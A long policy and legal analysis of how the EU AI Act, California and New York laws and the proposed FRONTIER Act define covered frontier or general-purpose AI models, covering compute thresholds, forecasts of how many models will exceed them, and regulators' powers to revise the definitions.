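Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its broad data and dangerous abilities. But it left the Commerce Department to set the technical conditions for reporting and, until then, applied the reporting rules to any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September, similarly counted any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations as a "covered model", whatever its data or purpose.

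Both rules would cover a chess program or a weather model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, but the current state laws would not. The weather model's data set might be huge, but it would consist entirely of measurements such as temperature, wind and pressure. A customer might adapt the model to predict waves or air pollution, but a court would probably treat these as closely related tasks in one field.

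The EU excludes narrow models too. The European Commission's guidelines rule out a weather model, like a chess program, because of its type of output and its narrow abilities. A speech transcriber and a model that increases the resolution of images meet the indicative criterion, but both are excluded because they can do only one kind of task well. The guidelines also exclude a sound-effects generator that can produce speech, but not speech that stays coherent over a short conversation.

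| Trained with 2 × 10^26 operations | Compute-only definition | State laws | EU general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Covered | Not covered | No |
| Weather model | Covered | Not covered | No |
| Speech transcriber | Covered | Not covered | No, although it meets the criterion |
| Image upscaler | Covered | Not covered | No, although it meets the criterion |
| Text-to-video generator | Covered | Unclear | Probably yes |

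The Commission's examples of excluded models all use 10^24 operations, but the reason for excluding them applies at any scale. The law presumes high-impact capabilities only for general-purpose models, so the provider of a transcriber trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would not have to contest that presumption. However, the exclusion depends on what the model can do, so a transcriber built from a language model would not be excluded if it could still answer questions well.

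Few developers seem to need these exclusions at the higher thresholds so far. Epoch AI searched for audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 operations and found no publicly disclosed ones. It also found no image generators at that level. But it lists three video models, OpenAI's Sora and Google DeepMind's Veo 2 and Veo 3, as probably above 10^25. It labels these entries speculative because it inferred the models' compute from the companies' computing resources and from how they outperformed Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less than 10^25.

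### Video generators and world models

Suppose a provider uses 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model that generates a minute of realistic video from a description of a scene. The model can't write software, answer chemistry questions or use a computer.

The generator is probably a general-purpose model, and the law presumes that it has high-impact capabilities. It meets the Commission's criterion because it creates video from text and used 400 times the indicative 10^23 operations. Its provider could argue that making video is a single task, like transcribing speech, but the guidelines say that text-to-video models can produce many kinds of visual content and so serve many distinct tasks.

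Whether a world model, which predicts how a scene will change after an action, meets the criterion can depend on the kind of input it accepts. A model that creates a scene from a written description and renders it as video meets the criterion. A model that starts from a photograph and responds only to a game controller doesn't, because it isn't a text-to-video model, even if the two networks are nearly identical. The second model could still be general-purpose under the Commission's exception for unusually capable models, but its provider would start with a much stronger case that it isn't.

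Under the state laws, the generator is far below the threshold. A version trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would pass the compute test, and film of almost every subject is clearly a broad data set. "Generality of output" is less certain because the model can show anything, but only as video. A robot controller raises much the same doubt. If a court found the output general enough, that version of the generator would be a frontier model even if nobody could find a way to cause a catastrophe with it.

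### How a provider contests the EU presumption

The AI Act gives the generator's provider a way out that the state laws don't. According to the Commission's guidelines, the procedure works as follows:

1. The provider sends the Commission its two-week notification, which gives the compute to two significant figures, here 4.0 × 10^25, and explains how the provider made the estimate.
2. With the notification, the provider can submit arguments that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The usual argument is that its capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models.
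3. The provider supports this with test results, or with forecasts if training isn't finished. The Commission also strongly advises it to describe the model's architecture, size, training data, inputs and outputs, and expected use of tools.
4. The Commission decides whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption. It considers how far the model exceeds the threshold, as well as its actual or expected abilities. The burden of producing evidence is on the provider.
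5. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission sends a draft decision and gives the provider a chance to respond. It must give reasons for its final decision either way.

The provider has to meet the systemic-risk duties while it waits for the Commission's decision. If the Commission accepts its argument, the duties end when the Commission informs the provider. If the Commission rejects it, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition, so filing an argument doesn't delay them. The Commission can also designate the model later on other grounds.

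The generator's provider has a strong case if the Commission compares the generator with all general-purpose models, since the best language models can write programs and plan experiments. The case is weaker if the comparison is only with other video models, because the generator may be among the best of them. The purpose of the category favours the wider comparison. As the Center for Data Innovation notes, the EU's code of practice concentrates on four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A video generator is unlikely to contribute much to the first three.

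Manipulation is harder to dismiss, because someone could use the model to fake a politician's speech or a military attack. The provider would have to show that the model itself adds little to what people can already fake. Pointing to watermarks or content filters wouldn't work, since safeguards don't take a model out of the category.

Providers could also struggle to find suitable test results. Epoch AI reports that there are no standard benchmarks for frontier image and video models, so developers ask people which of two clips they prefer. These tests compare a generator with its direct competitors, so a good result would be evidence against the provider. Failing scores on ordinary programming or science tests would be more useful to the provider, although nobody would expect a video generator to pass them.

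### How many models will pass the thresholds?

The 2023 executive order introduced the 10^26 threshold when no model on the market had reached it. Epoch AI identifies Grok 3, released by xAI in February 2025, as the first model in its data above that level. Two months later, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast how many more models would exceed it by the end of 2028.

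They used 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch AI's database of notable models, and built the forecast in five steps:

1. They projected that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1 times a year. This is a weighted average of a published forecast (3.4) and the historical trend in training (6.3), with three times as much weight on the forecast: 0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1.
2. They assigned 40% of that compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.
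3. They assumed that the largest training run would take roughly 5% to 50% of each year's training compute.
4. They divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the same proportions as in the past, which gives about 90% of it to models within a factor of ten of the largest.
5. A program drew individual models of each size until the compute ran out, then counted those above each threshold. It repeated this 1,000 times with different assumptions.

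The median results were:

| Models | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by year's end | 23 | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
| Above 10^26, total by year's end | 0 | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new that year | 31 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 90% intervals for the end of 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP.

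A threshold defined relative to the largest run would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025. Suppose the largest run uses 16% of the year's training compute, and runs within a factor of ten of it are on average 40% as large. Then 90% of the year's compute is enough for 0.90 / (0.16 × 0.40), or about 14, such runs. The calculation doesn't depend on total compute, so the count stays the same as the industry grows.

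The figures of 165 and 15 models are not directly comparable, because the first includes every model since the threshold was first passed and the second covers a single year. In 2028 alone, the median counts rise by 48 models above 10^25 and 34 above 10^26, so a fixed threshold would still capture two or three times as many new models that year as the relative one.

Kumar and Manning checked their method by running it on 2020 to 2023, and the actual counts all fell within its 90% intervals. This is limited support, since they had used data from the same years to build the model. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) reached similar figures by projecting investment in the largest computing cluster. It forecast about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. It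 drew on the same database as Kumar and Manning, so the two forecasts are not fully independent. Both count only notable models, so they probably miss some smaller ones. They also include models that a particular law might not reach, such as those available only in China.

Epoch AI lists 33 models at or above 10^25 operations, the newest from mid-2025. That count is almost exactly halfway between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025, so the forecast was on track at that point. Another 22 models might belong on the list. The list includes none of the large models released in 2026, so it can't confirm the forecast of 77 for the end of this year.

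Even the existing entries are uncertain, because many developers don't disclose their compute. Epoch AI estimates some figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its estimate for Claude 3 Opus is 1.6 × 10^25, but with an error of that size, the true figure could be anywhere from 7 × 10^24 to 3.5 × 10^25. A regulator that relied on outside estimates often couldn't tell whether a model was above the threshold.

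### Is growth the same as over-inclusion?

The Center for Data Innovation sees the rising number of covered systems as a failure of the definition, because the threshold was meant for a handful and will soon cover a couple of hundred. But a model doesn't become safer when others overtake it. If the original model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations could help someone make a weapon, a model with the same abilities in 2028 could too.

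Later models will probably be more capable than earlier ones trained with the same compute. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations in 2028 would be as capable as one trained with 5.4 × 10^27, or 27 times as many, in 2025. The number of covered models could therefore be rising partly because more models are dangerous.

Growth makes a definition over-inclusive only if the danger from a given ability falls over time. It might fall because software companies have fixed the flaws that a model of that level can find, or because years of use have revealed no serious harm. Kumar and Manning leave open whether risk depends on a model's absolute compute or its distance from the frontier. The Institute for Law & AI expected that regulators would eventually become confident that some covered systems no longer needed special attention. It also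 warned that better efficiency, distillation and inference scaling could make models below the threshold worth covering, so a fixed threshold might include low-risk systems while missing riskier ones.

### The dispute over Anthropic's draft bill

A disagreement about a lower threshold became public in October 2026. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would cover developers of models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the level in the state laws. It would apply only to developers that also have more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company then turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with congressional offices. Politico published the text on October 16.

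David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to the bill the next day. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The proposed threshold of 10^25 operations is about 100 times lower than the roughly 10^27 that leading models take. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he repeated the objection on November 30 and argued that large companies could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Sacks had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture" in August, meaning that it wanted rules only it could easily follow, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV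 for AI* (2026).

TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as containing "sensible policies". *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a longer reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team. He described the draft as a translation of the framework into legislative language that could still be improved. He defended its "risk thresholds" as taken directly from California law, but said it was probably time to re-evaluate them. These thresholds are the amounts of harm that would justify blocking a model. Sacks objected to the separate compute threshold.

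Sacks is right that training a model with 10^25 operations no longer puts it at the frontier. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, such a training run would cost about $7 million, which many start-ups could afford. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, a threshold of 10^25 would cover about three times as many models at the end of 2026 as the states' threshold.

But the framework's financial test addresses much of the objection. A start-up that spent $7 million on a training run and had $20 million in revenue would have no duties, whereas under the state laws a small company still has the lighter duties if its model took more than 10^26 operations to train. If the final bill kept the financial test, the companies most likely to face unnecessary rules would be large ones, such as a software firm with $600 million in AI revenue and a model far behind the best. The number of such firms would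 grow, so Sacks's complaint is strongest about the long run. The framework also proposes a yearly review of the criteria.

The draft would have covered more models than the FRONTIER Act while giving the government less power over each, and safety advocates criticized it as too weak. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous model harder to stop. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and that no other agency could suspend one. Anthropic agreed to rewrite the clause overriding state laws.

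### Weighing unnecessary coverage against a missed system

The Center for Data Innovation compares over-inclusion to a tax, since developers of harmless models would pay for risk assessments, audits and reports. Whether that cost is worthwhile can be written as a simple condition:

p × r × L > c

Here p is the probability that the model would contribute to a catastrophe in a given year, r is the fraction of that risk the duties would remove, L is the loss and c is the yearly cost of coverage. Suppose compliance costs $2 million a year and removes a tenth of the risk. For a loss of $1 billion, the minimum property damage under the American definition, coverage is worthwhile if p is above 2%. For a loss of $100 billion, the threshold is 0.02%.

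For a chess program, p is practically zero, so even very cheap duties would be a waste. A general-purpose language model behind the frontier is harder to judge. Reasonable estimates of its p could differ by a factor of 100, so Sacks and Anthropic could agree on every cost in the formula and still disagree about where to set the threshold.

The formula also leaves out the regulator's time. Kumar and Manning warn that the growing number of models could strain governments' ability to enforce the rules. An office with enough staff to study 15 models a year closely would have to skim the reports on 48. Beyond some point, then, covering more harmless models makes the regulator more likely to miss a dangerous one that the law also covers.

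It is also easier to notice when a definition wrongly covers a harmless model than when it misses a dangerous one. A company that faces unnecessary duties knows it, has a reason to complain, and holds the test results that would prove its case. Nobody has to test or report on a dangerous model outside the definition, so the first clear evidence might be the harm itself. This favours a low threshold if harmless models can leave the category easily. The EU's procedure only partly allows this, because a provider has to comply in full until the Commission decides. California, New York and Illinois offer no way for an individual model to leave the category, so a low threshold would be harder to justify there.

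## Can regulators correct a wrong classification without a new law?

Regulators can correct some wrong classifications, but they have more power to change the numbers in the definitions than the words. The European Commission can add a single model to the systemic-risk category and can move the compute threshold up or down. California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes, while New York's regulator can write rules to carry out the statute. Under the proposed FRONTIER Act, a federal official could raise the thresholds but not lower them. None of these regulators can rewrite the definitions of "general-purpose AI model" or "foundation model", which many of the hard cases depend on.

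### Designating one model in the EU

The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk however little compute its training used. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 52*, it can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. It has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, a law firm's copy of the criteria, lists what the Commission must consider:

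- the number of parameters
- the size or quality of the data set
- the training compute, or an estimate of it from cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, and the state of the art for each kind
- test results, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how easily it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users in the EU
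- the number of registered end users

No single criterion settles the matter, because the European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment.

This power suits the robot controller that took 3 × 10^24 operations to train. If 12,000 European businesses registered to use it, the Commission could rely on the controller's impact without showing that it matched the best language models. The criteria also help with the problem solver, whose small network depends on a library of programs. The Commission could treat the library as a tool and judge the network by what it can do with that tool.

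The criterion on tools is less useful for a group of small models. If one language model directs the others, the Commission could designate that model and count the others as its tools. But a keyword router isn't such a model, so the Commission would have to assess the 50 specialist models behind it one at a time, and each might look unremarkable.

A provider can ask the Commission to reassess a designation after six months, if it has detailed reasons that arose since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again.

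### Designation requires a general-purpose model

Article 52 allows the European Commission to designate "a general-purpose AI model", and *Article 51* uses the same term for every route into the systemic-risk category. The Commission therefore can't use designation to cover a system that isn't a general-purpose model.

This matters most for the planner trained only to break into computer networks. Its narrow range of tasks would probably keep it outside the definition, however dangerous it was, and the Commission could not designate it. The planner for 5,000 domains and the robot controller have a better chance of qualifying, but the Commission would first have to show that they display significant generality.

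The Commission could cite Annex XIII to argue for including systems that don't work mainly with language. The annex mentions biological sequences as a possible type of input or output, which suggests that legislators didn't expect every general-purpose model to be language-based. A provider could answer that the example refers to language models that can also process such sequences.

The Commission can revise its guidelines to recognise models that act competently in many fields, whatever their output. This would remove the published criterion that the providers of the planner and the controller could now cite, although a court could still disagree with the new guidelines. Changing the definition itself would take legislation. The definition is in Article 3, and the European Commission's *Article 97* doesn't include Article 3 among the provisions that the Commission can amend or add to by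 itself.

Another possibility is to regulate a narrow system by its use. The Commission can amend the Act's list of high-risk uses, according to a European Commission Q&A (2025). An amendment could cover a planner sold to run a power grid, for example, without testing how general it is. This approach would work poorly for a hacking program, because criminals don't declare the intended use of their software.

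Designation also takes staff and information. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 77 models will pass 10^25 operations by the end of 2026. That would be about two models per employee, not counting smaller models. The unit would have little chance of noticing if one customer's copy of a model had learned dangerous laboratory techniques.

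In February 2026, the Commission gave lower priority to further rules on the designation criteria, according to an internal document described in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The Commission can still designate models under the existing Annex XIII, but providers will have less guidance on how it weighs the criteria.

### Moving the European threshold

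The European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which adjusts limited parts of a law without the full legislative procedure. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission has said in a published answer that it could also add further thresholds.

Before adopting a delegated act, the Commission must consult experts from the member states. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. If neither objects, the act enters into force. At any time, either institution can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt delegated acts.

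Raising the compute threshold would do less damage in the EU than in the American states. If the Commission raised it to 10^26 operations, a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations that matched the best in the world would still belong in the category, but the Commission would have to prove the model's capabilities instead of presuming them.

Lowering the threshold to 10^24 would extend the presumption to the robot controller, if it was a general-purpose model, but also to a great many ordinary language models. A separate threshold for particular kinds of model would be more precise. But LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) explains that delegated acts can change or add only "non-essential" elements of a law. A provider might therefore challenge a new test, such as one based on inference compute, as too large a change.

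Most of the pressure so far has been to raise the threshold. When the Commission proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, complained that the package missed a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April 2026 experts and EU governments had also urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The consolidated Act of July 27 still had 10^25, which shows that regulators may not use a power to update a definition quickly even when they have it.

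### California's yearly recommendations

California's Department of Technology must review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year and send recommendations to the Legislature. The first report is due by January 1, 2027. The department could recommend, for example, that self-play count as training or that robot controllers have a lower threshold, but the definitions would not change until the Legislature passed a bill and the governor signed it.

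The list of terms for review omits "foundation model" and "artificial intelligence model". The department could still suggest replacing "foundation model" in the definition of a frontier model, and legislators can amend any term. But the statute directs the yearly review towards the size of models and companies, while most of the uncertainty about unfamiliar architectures comes from the two omitted terms.

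An earlier version of Senate Bill 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a September 11, 2025 hearing, lists the removal of this power among the changes meant to address opponents' concerns. The sponsors also raised the revenue test for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and dropped foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill.

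The state's previous attempt, SB 1047, would have let an agency set the compute threshold from 2027. But *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that the final version also required a training cost above $100 million, a figure only the Legislature could have changed. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, training the robot controller would cost about $2 million, so the agency could not have brought it under the bill by lowering the compute threshold.

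### Does New York's rulemaking power cover definitions?

New York's Department of Financial Services will have an office that can adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed". Davis Wright Tremaine calls this authority broad and contrasts it with California, where the agency in charge has no such general power. The New York office can probably use this power to explain the definitions, but not to change them.

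A rule could define records of self-play as a "data set" and count generating them towards the original training run. Both are possible readings of the statute, and the office needs some reading to enforce it. But a rule that lowered the threshold to 10^25 operations would contradict the statute, which sets it at 10^26.

Other parts of the act in the New York State Senate's text support this limit. From 2028, the office must publish a yearly report that includes any "recommended updates to this article", which implies that the legislature makes the updates. The act also specifically permits the office to decide which federal reporting rules companies can follow instead of New York's, but gives it no similar permission for the definitions.

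The office can also consider additional reporting requirements, but a separate section limits the whole act to frontier models. The office therefore couldn't demand safety reports from the maker of the robot controller. The act doesn't let the office exempt a harmless model that meets the definition either, although a narrow reading of "generality of output" could in effect exempt a video generator.

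### The FRONTIER Act's one-way adjustment

The FRONTIER Act would allow the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to "increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, and any change would take effect at least 180 days after publication of the final rule.

The U.S. House bill requires the Under Secretary to set the thresholds so that they cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out the rest. That standard could justify raising or lowering the thresholds, but the Under Secretary could only raise them. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years. At the first review, the Under Secretary could leave the threshold unchanged but could not lower it to reflect that gain.

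The Under Secretary can therefore use this power to exempt systems that the law wrongly covers, but not to add systems that it wrongly leaves out. Even the exemptions are imprecise. Suppose the Under Secretary wants to exempt a harmless video generator trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Raising the threshold to that level would also exempt every language model trained with less, including one that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and could help with a cyberattack. The Under Secretary could raise the financial tests instead, but they depend on the company's size, not on the danger of its model.

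The Under Secretary would have a little more influence over how to count compute, through the criteria for substantial modifications. These might cover adding a large library of programs to a neural network, since the bill's examples include adding a new feature. The criteria would help only if the network already counted as a foundation model.

If Congress passed the bill, it could also make it harder for states to correct a wrong classification. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, and it targets the laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state might argue that a dangerous robot controller outside the federal definition isn't frontier AI, so states can still regulate it. Developers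 would probably disagree, and a court would have to decide.

### Can a federal agency reinterpret the words?

An official who can't change a definition can only interpret it. Until 2024, under a doctrine known as Chevron deference, US federal courts had to accept an agency's interpretation if the statute was ambiguous and the interpretation was reasonable. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Courts now decide the statute's meaning themselves and follow an agency's view only as far as they find it persuasive.

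The Institute for Law & AI's paper illustrates the change with a dispute about the term "small electric motor". Congress had told the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for such motors, but the statute's definition didn't settle how powerful a small motor could be. In 2010, the department issued a rule covering motors from 0.25 to 3 horsepower. A manufacturers' association sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower weren't small. In 2011, a court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's reading reasonable.

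Today the department would have a harder time. The statute told it to set standards but didn't explicitly authorise it to define the term. A court would compare the two definitions and choose the one that fitted the statute better, unless it found that Congress had implicitly given the department that power.

The FRONTIER Act would put the Under Secretary in much the same position. The bill authorises rules on thresholds and modifications, among other subjects, but not on the meaning of "foundation model". If the Under Secretary issued a rule that practice in 5,000 simulated domains is a "broad data set", the planner's developer could sue, and a judge would decide what "broad" means. The Under Secretary's technical reasoning might persuade the judge, but the judge wouldn't have to accept it just because it was reasonable. The paper predicts that some agencies will regulate more cautiously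 to avoid such lawsuits.

State courts have their own rules on deference, so *Loper Bright* doesn't control how New York's courts review a New York agency. It also doesn't stop Congress from explicitly giving an agency the power to define a term. Deciding how broad that power should be is harder. An agency allowed to adjust only a compute threshold can't respond to a breakthrough that makes compute a poor measure. A very broad power would let unelected officials decide whom to regulate and could face a constitutional challenge.

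Congress could probably let the Under Secretary lower the threshold without violating the constitutional limit on delegation. Under current doctrine, Congress can delegate rulemaking if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935. The FRONTIER Act tells the agency to cover developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that don't, which looks specific enough. The Court may tighten the doctrine, but for now the bar on lowering the threshold seems to be a political choice.

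### When the measure itself becomes obsolete

American export controls on supercomputers show why adjusting a number may not be enough. In the 1990s and early 2000s, these rules defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Ordinary commercial computers soon became fast enough to meet the definition, and the Clinton administration had to raise the threshold repeatedly so that the controls wouldn't hurt American computer makers.

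Eventually MTOPS became obsolete as a unit, and for several years the controls were "ineffective at best", according to the Institute for Law & AI. By then, regulators could not fix the problem by changing the threshold and needed a different measure.

The same could happen to training compute. If most dangerous systems remain large language models, adjusting the 10^26 threshold from time to time might work for years. But the robot controller and the problem solver's network use little training compute, and a threshold low enough to cover them would also cover huge numbers of harmless models. The FRONTIER Act's official couldn't switch to another measure. The European Commission has more flexibility, because it can add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act.

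Changing a federal regulation is often slow, too. An agency usually has to publish a proposal, take and respond to public comments, and publish a final rule. This takes several months to several years, and a White House review of important rules can add months. Agencies can skip steps for good cause. In October 2023, the Commerce Department waived the usual 30-day wait for a rule restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China.

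### The five cases compared

The table applies these powers to the failures found in the earlier cases. California isn't in it because its department can only make recommendations.

| Failure | European Commission | New York's office | FRONTIER Act official |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-purpose planner whose generality is in doubt | New guidelines, subject to the courts | A rule on what the words mean, subject to the courts | An interpretation that a court need not accept |
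| Planner trained only for hacking | No remedy | No remedy | No remedy |
| Capable robot controller below the threshold | Designation, if it is general-purpose | No remedy | No remedy |
| Small network with a dangerous library | Designation, if the network is general-purpose | Perhaps a rule on what counts as training | Perhaps the criteria for substantial modifications |
| Customer's copy that learns dangerous skills | Designation, if the Commission finds out | No remedy | No remedy |
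| 50 specialists behind a router | Designation one model at a time | Perhaps a rule treating the group as one model | Doubtful |
| Harmless model above the threshold | Release at the provider's request, or a higher threshold | No power to exempt it | A higher threshold for all models |

### Why not wait and amend the law?

There is a good case for leaving the definitions alone until a dangerous system of a new kind appears, then changing the law. Legislators who write rules for an architecture that doesn't exist yet have to guess how it will work, and a wrong guess could burden harmless research for years. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a group report from the Carnegie Endowment, calls this an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective policies and acting too late can leave people exposed to serious risks. The report presents SB 53 as a partial answer, because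 the law makes companies produce evidence that legislators can use later.

Legislatures can also move fast. New York's senate received the bill amending the RAISE Act on January 8, 2026, and the governor signed it eleven weeks later. The European Commission proposed its amendments to the AI Act in November 2025, and Parliament approved a compromise on June 16, 2026, according to the Council of the EU. The changes became law in July, eight months after the proposal. If new architectures develop gradually, as Heim and Koessler expect, that might be soon enough.

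Both of those amendments had unusual advantages. Governor Hochul had already agreed on changes with New York's legislature when she signed the original act, and the European package mainly postponed duties. A bill that imposed duties on a new group of companies would probably meet more resistance, as SB 53 did.

The original AI Act took much longer. The Commission proposed it in April 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models, and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the Council and Parliament added one during the negotiations. The Act was published in July 2024, and the Commission could enforce the new chapter only from August 2026. Legislators could respond to large language models partly because the bill was still unfinished. If they had passed it in 2022, they would have needed a new bill.

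A delay that long matters when training methods improve quickly. If training efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed to reach a given ability would fall by a factor of about 35 over the 39 months between the AI Act's proposal and its publication.

Waiting for an amendment also works only if legislators learn of the wrong classification in time. SB 53 produces evidence mainly about frontier models. Reporting incidents involving smaller foundation models is voluntary, and a company that makes only robot controllers or hacking planners isn't a frontier developer. The Legislature will therefore receive the least information about the systems most likely to require an amendment.

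## Would other kinds of definition sort these systems better?

Legislators amending a frontier AI law could replace training compute as its main test. Existing bills and proposals contain four alternatives: whether a system performs as well as a large model from 2024, how close it is to the best available system, whether it has dangerous abilities, and how large its developer is. The five systems to sort, all assumed to be trained in 2026, are the planner for 5,000 simulated domains, the robot controller trained from scratch, the problem solver with a library of programs, the language model with daily updates, and the 50 specialists behind a router.

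### As capable as a large model from 2024

The version of SB 1047 that the California Senate passed in May 2024 had a compute threshold, but it also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" to a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, the drafters added this second test to keep the law from becoming obsolete as training became more efficient.

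If efficiency triples every year, the compute needed to match the 2024 model is:

C = 10^26 / 3^t

Here t is the number of years since 2024. The threshold falls to 1.1 × 10^25 operations in 2026, 3.7 × 10^24 in 2027 and 1.4 × 10^23 in 2030, without a new law or regulation.

A developer can apply this test before training because it depends on what people could reasonably expect. The developer has to forecast the model's scores on benchmarks "commonly used to quantify the general performance of state-of-the-art foundation models" and compare them with those of the 2024 model. But no model in Epoch AI's data had passed 10^26 operations by the end of 2024, so the developer would have to estimate a hypothetical model's scores.

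The scores also depend on how long a model is given to think, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The same model might match the 2024 standard with an hour per question but not with a minute.

The test works best for the language model with daily updates. Its developer used 6 × 10^25 operations before release, over five times the 2026 figure, so the law would cover it immediately instead of after 200 days. Each of the 50 specialists used 4 × 10^24 operations, which is too few in 2026 but enough in 2027. A specialist might still score below a general model of the same size, since the benchmarks test many fields.

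The planner and the robot controller would fail this test however capable they were, because the usual benchmarks consist mostly of written questions and neither system can write an answer. Even a planner that could run a national power grid would score zero on a science exam. The bill's ordinary compute test would have covered the planner, if self-play counted as training, but not the controller.

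The problem solver could take programming and chemistry tests and might do well. However, the bill's definition depended on the performance people could expect from the compute used in training. If building the library wasn't training, the developer could argue that nobody would expect such results from a network trained with 10^24 operations.

The test would cover more harmless models over time, because its standard stays at the 2024 level. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the 1.4 × 10^23 operations needed to meet that standard in 2030 would cost about $100,000. The final version of SB 1047 dropped the test and included a $100 million minimum training cost, which would exclude models that cost so little to train.

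### Close to the best available

A relative definition compares models with each other instead of with a fixed standard. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The comparison can use ordinary benchmarks or assessments of high-risk abilities. The group wrote this definition to decide who could join, so it didn't need the precision of a statute.

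Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use a similar definition in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes independent audits of AI companies. Their definition covers general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) allow no time lag in *From Principles to Rules*, so a system must match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones.

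Suppose the best score on a set of benchmarks was 60 a year ago and is 80 now. A system that scores 65 is at the frontier under both 12-month definitions, but not under the one without a lag. In another year, the threshold under the 12-month definitions will be 80, and the system will leave the category unless it has improved. This keeps the number of covered systems manageable, but a system can leave the category without becoming any safer.

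The number of systems in the category also depends on how fast scores rise. Brundage and colleagues warn that very few systems would qualify if scores rose more slowly. For example, if the best score rose only from 80 to 81 in a year, a system would need at least 80 to qualify.

A developer can't know before training whether its system will qualify. It can forecast its own score, but it would also have to predict what its competitors will release in the meantime. A legislature could reduce this uncertainty by having a regulator publish the qualifying score each year, although the developer still wouldn't know its own score until it tested the system.

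Whether a definition covers systems as well as models makes a large difference for the problem solver. Under the auditing proposal, a tester would run the network, engine and library together and measure what customers use. Under the Forum's definition, the developer could still argue that only the network is a model.

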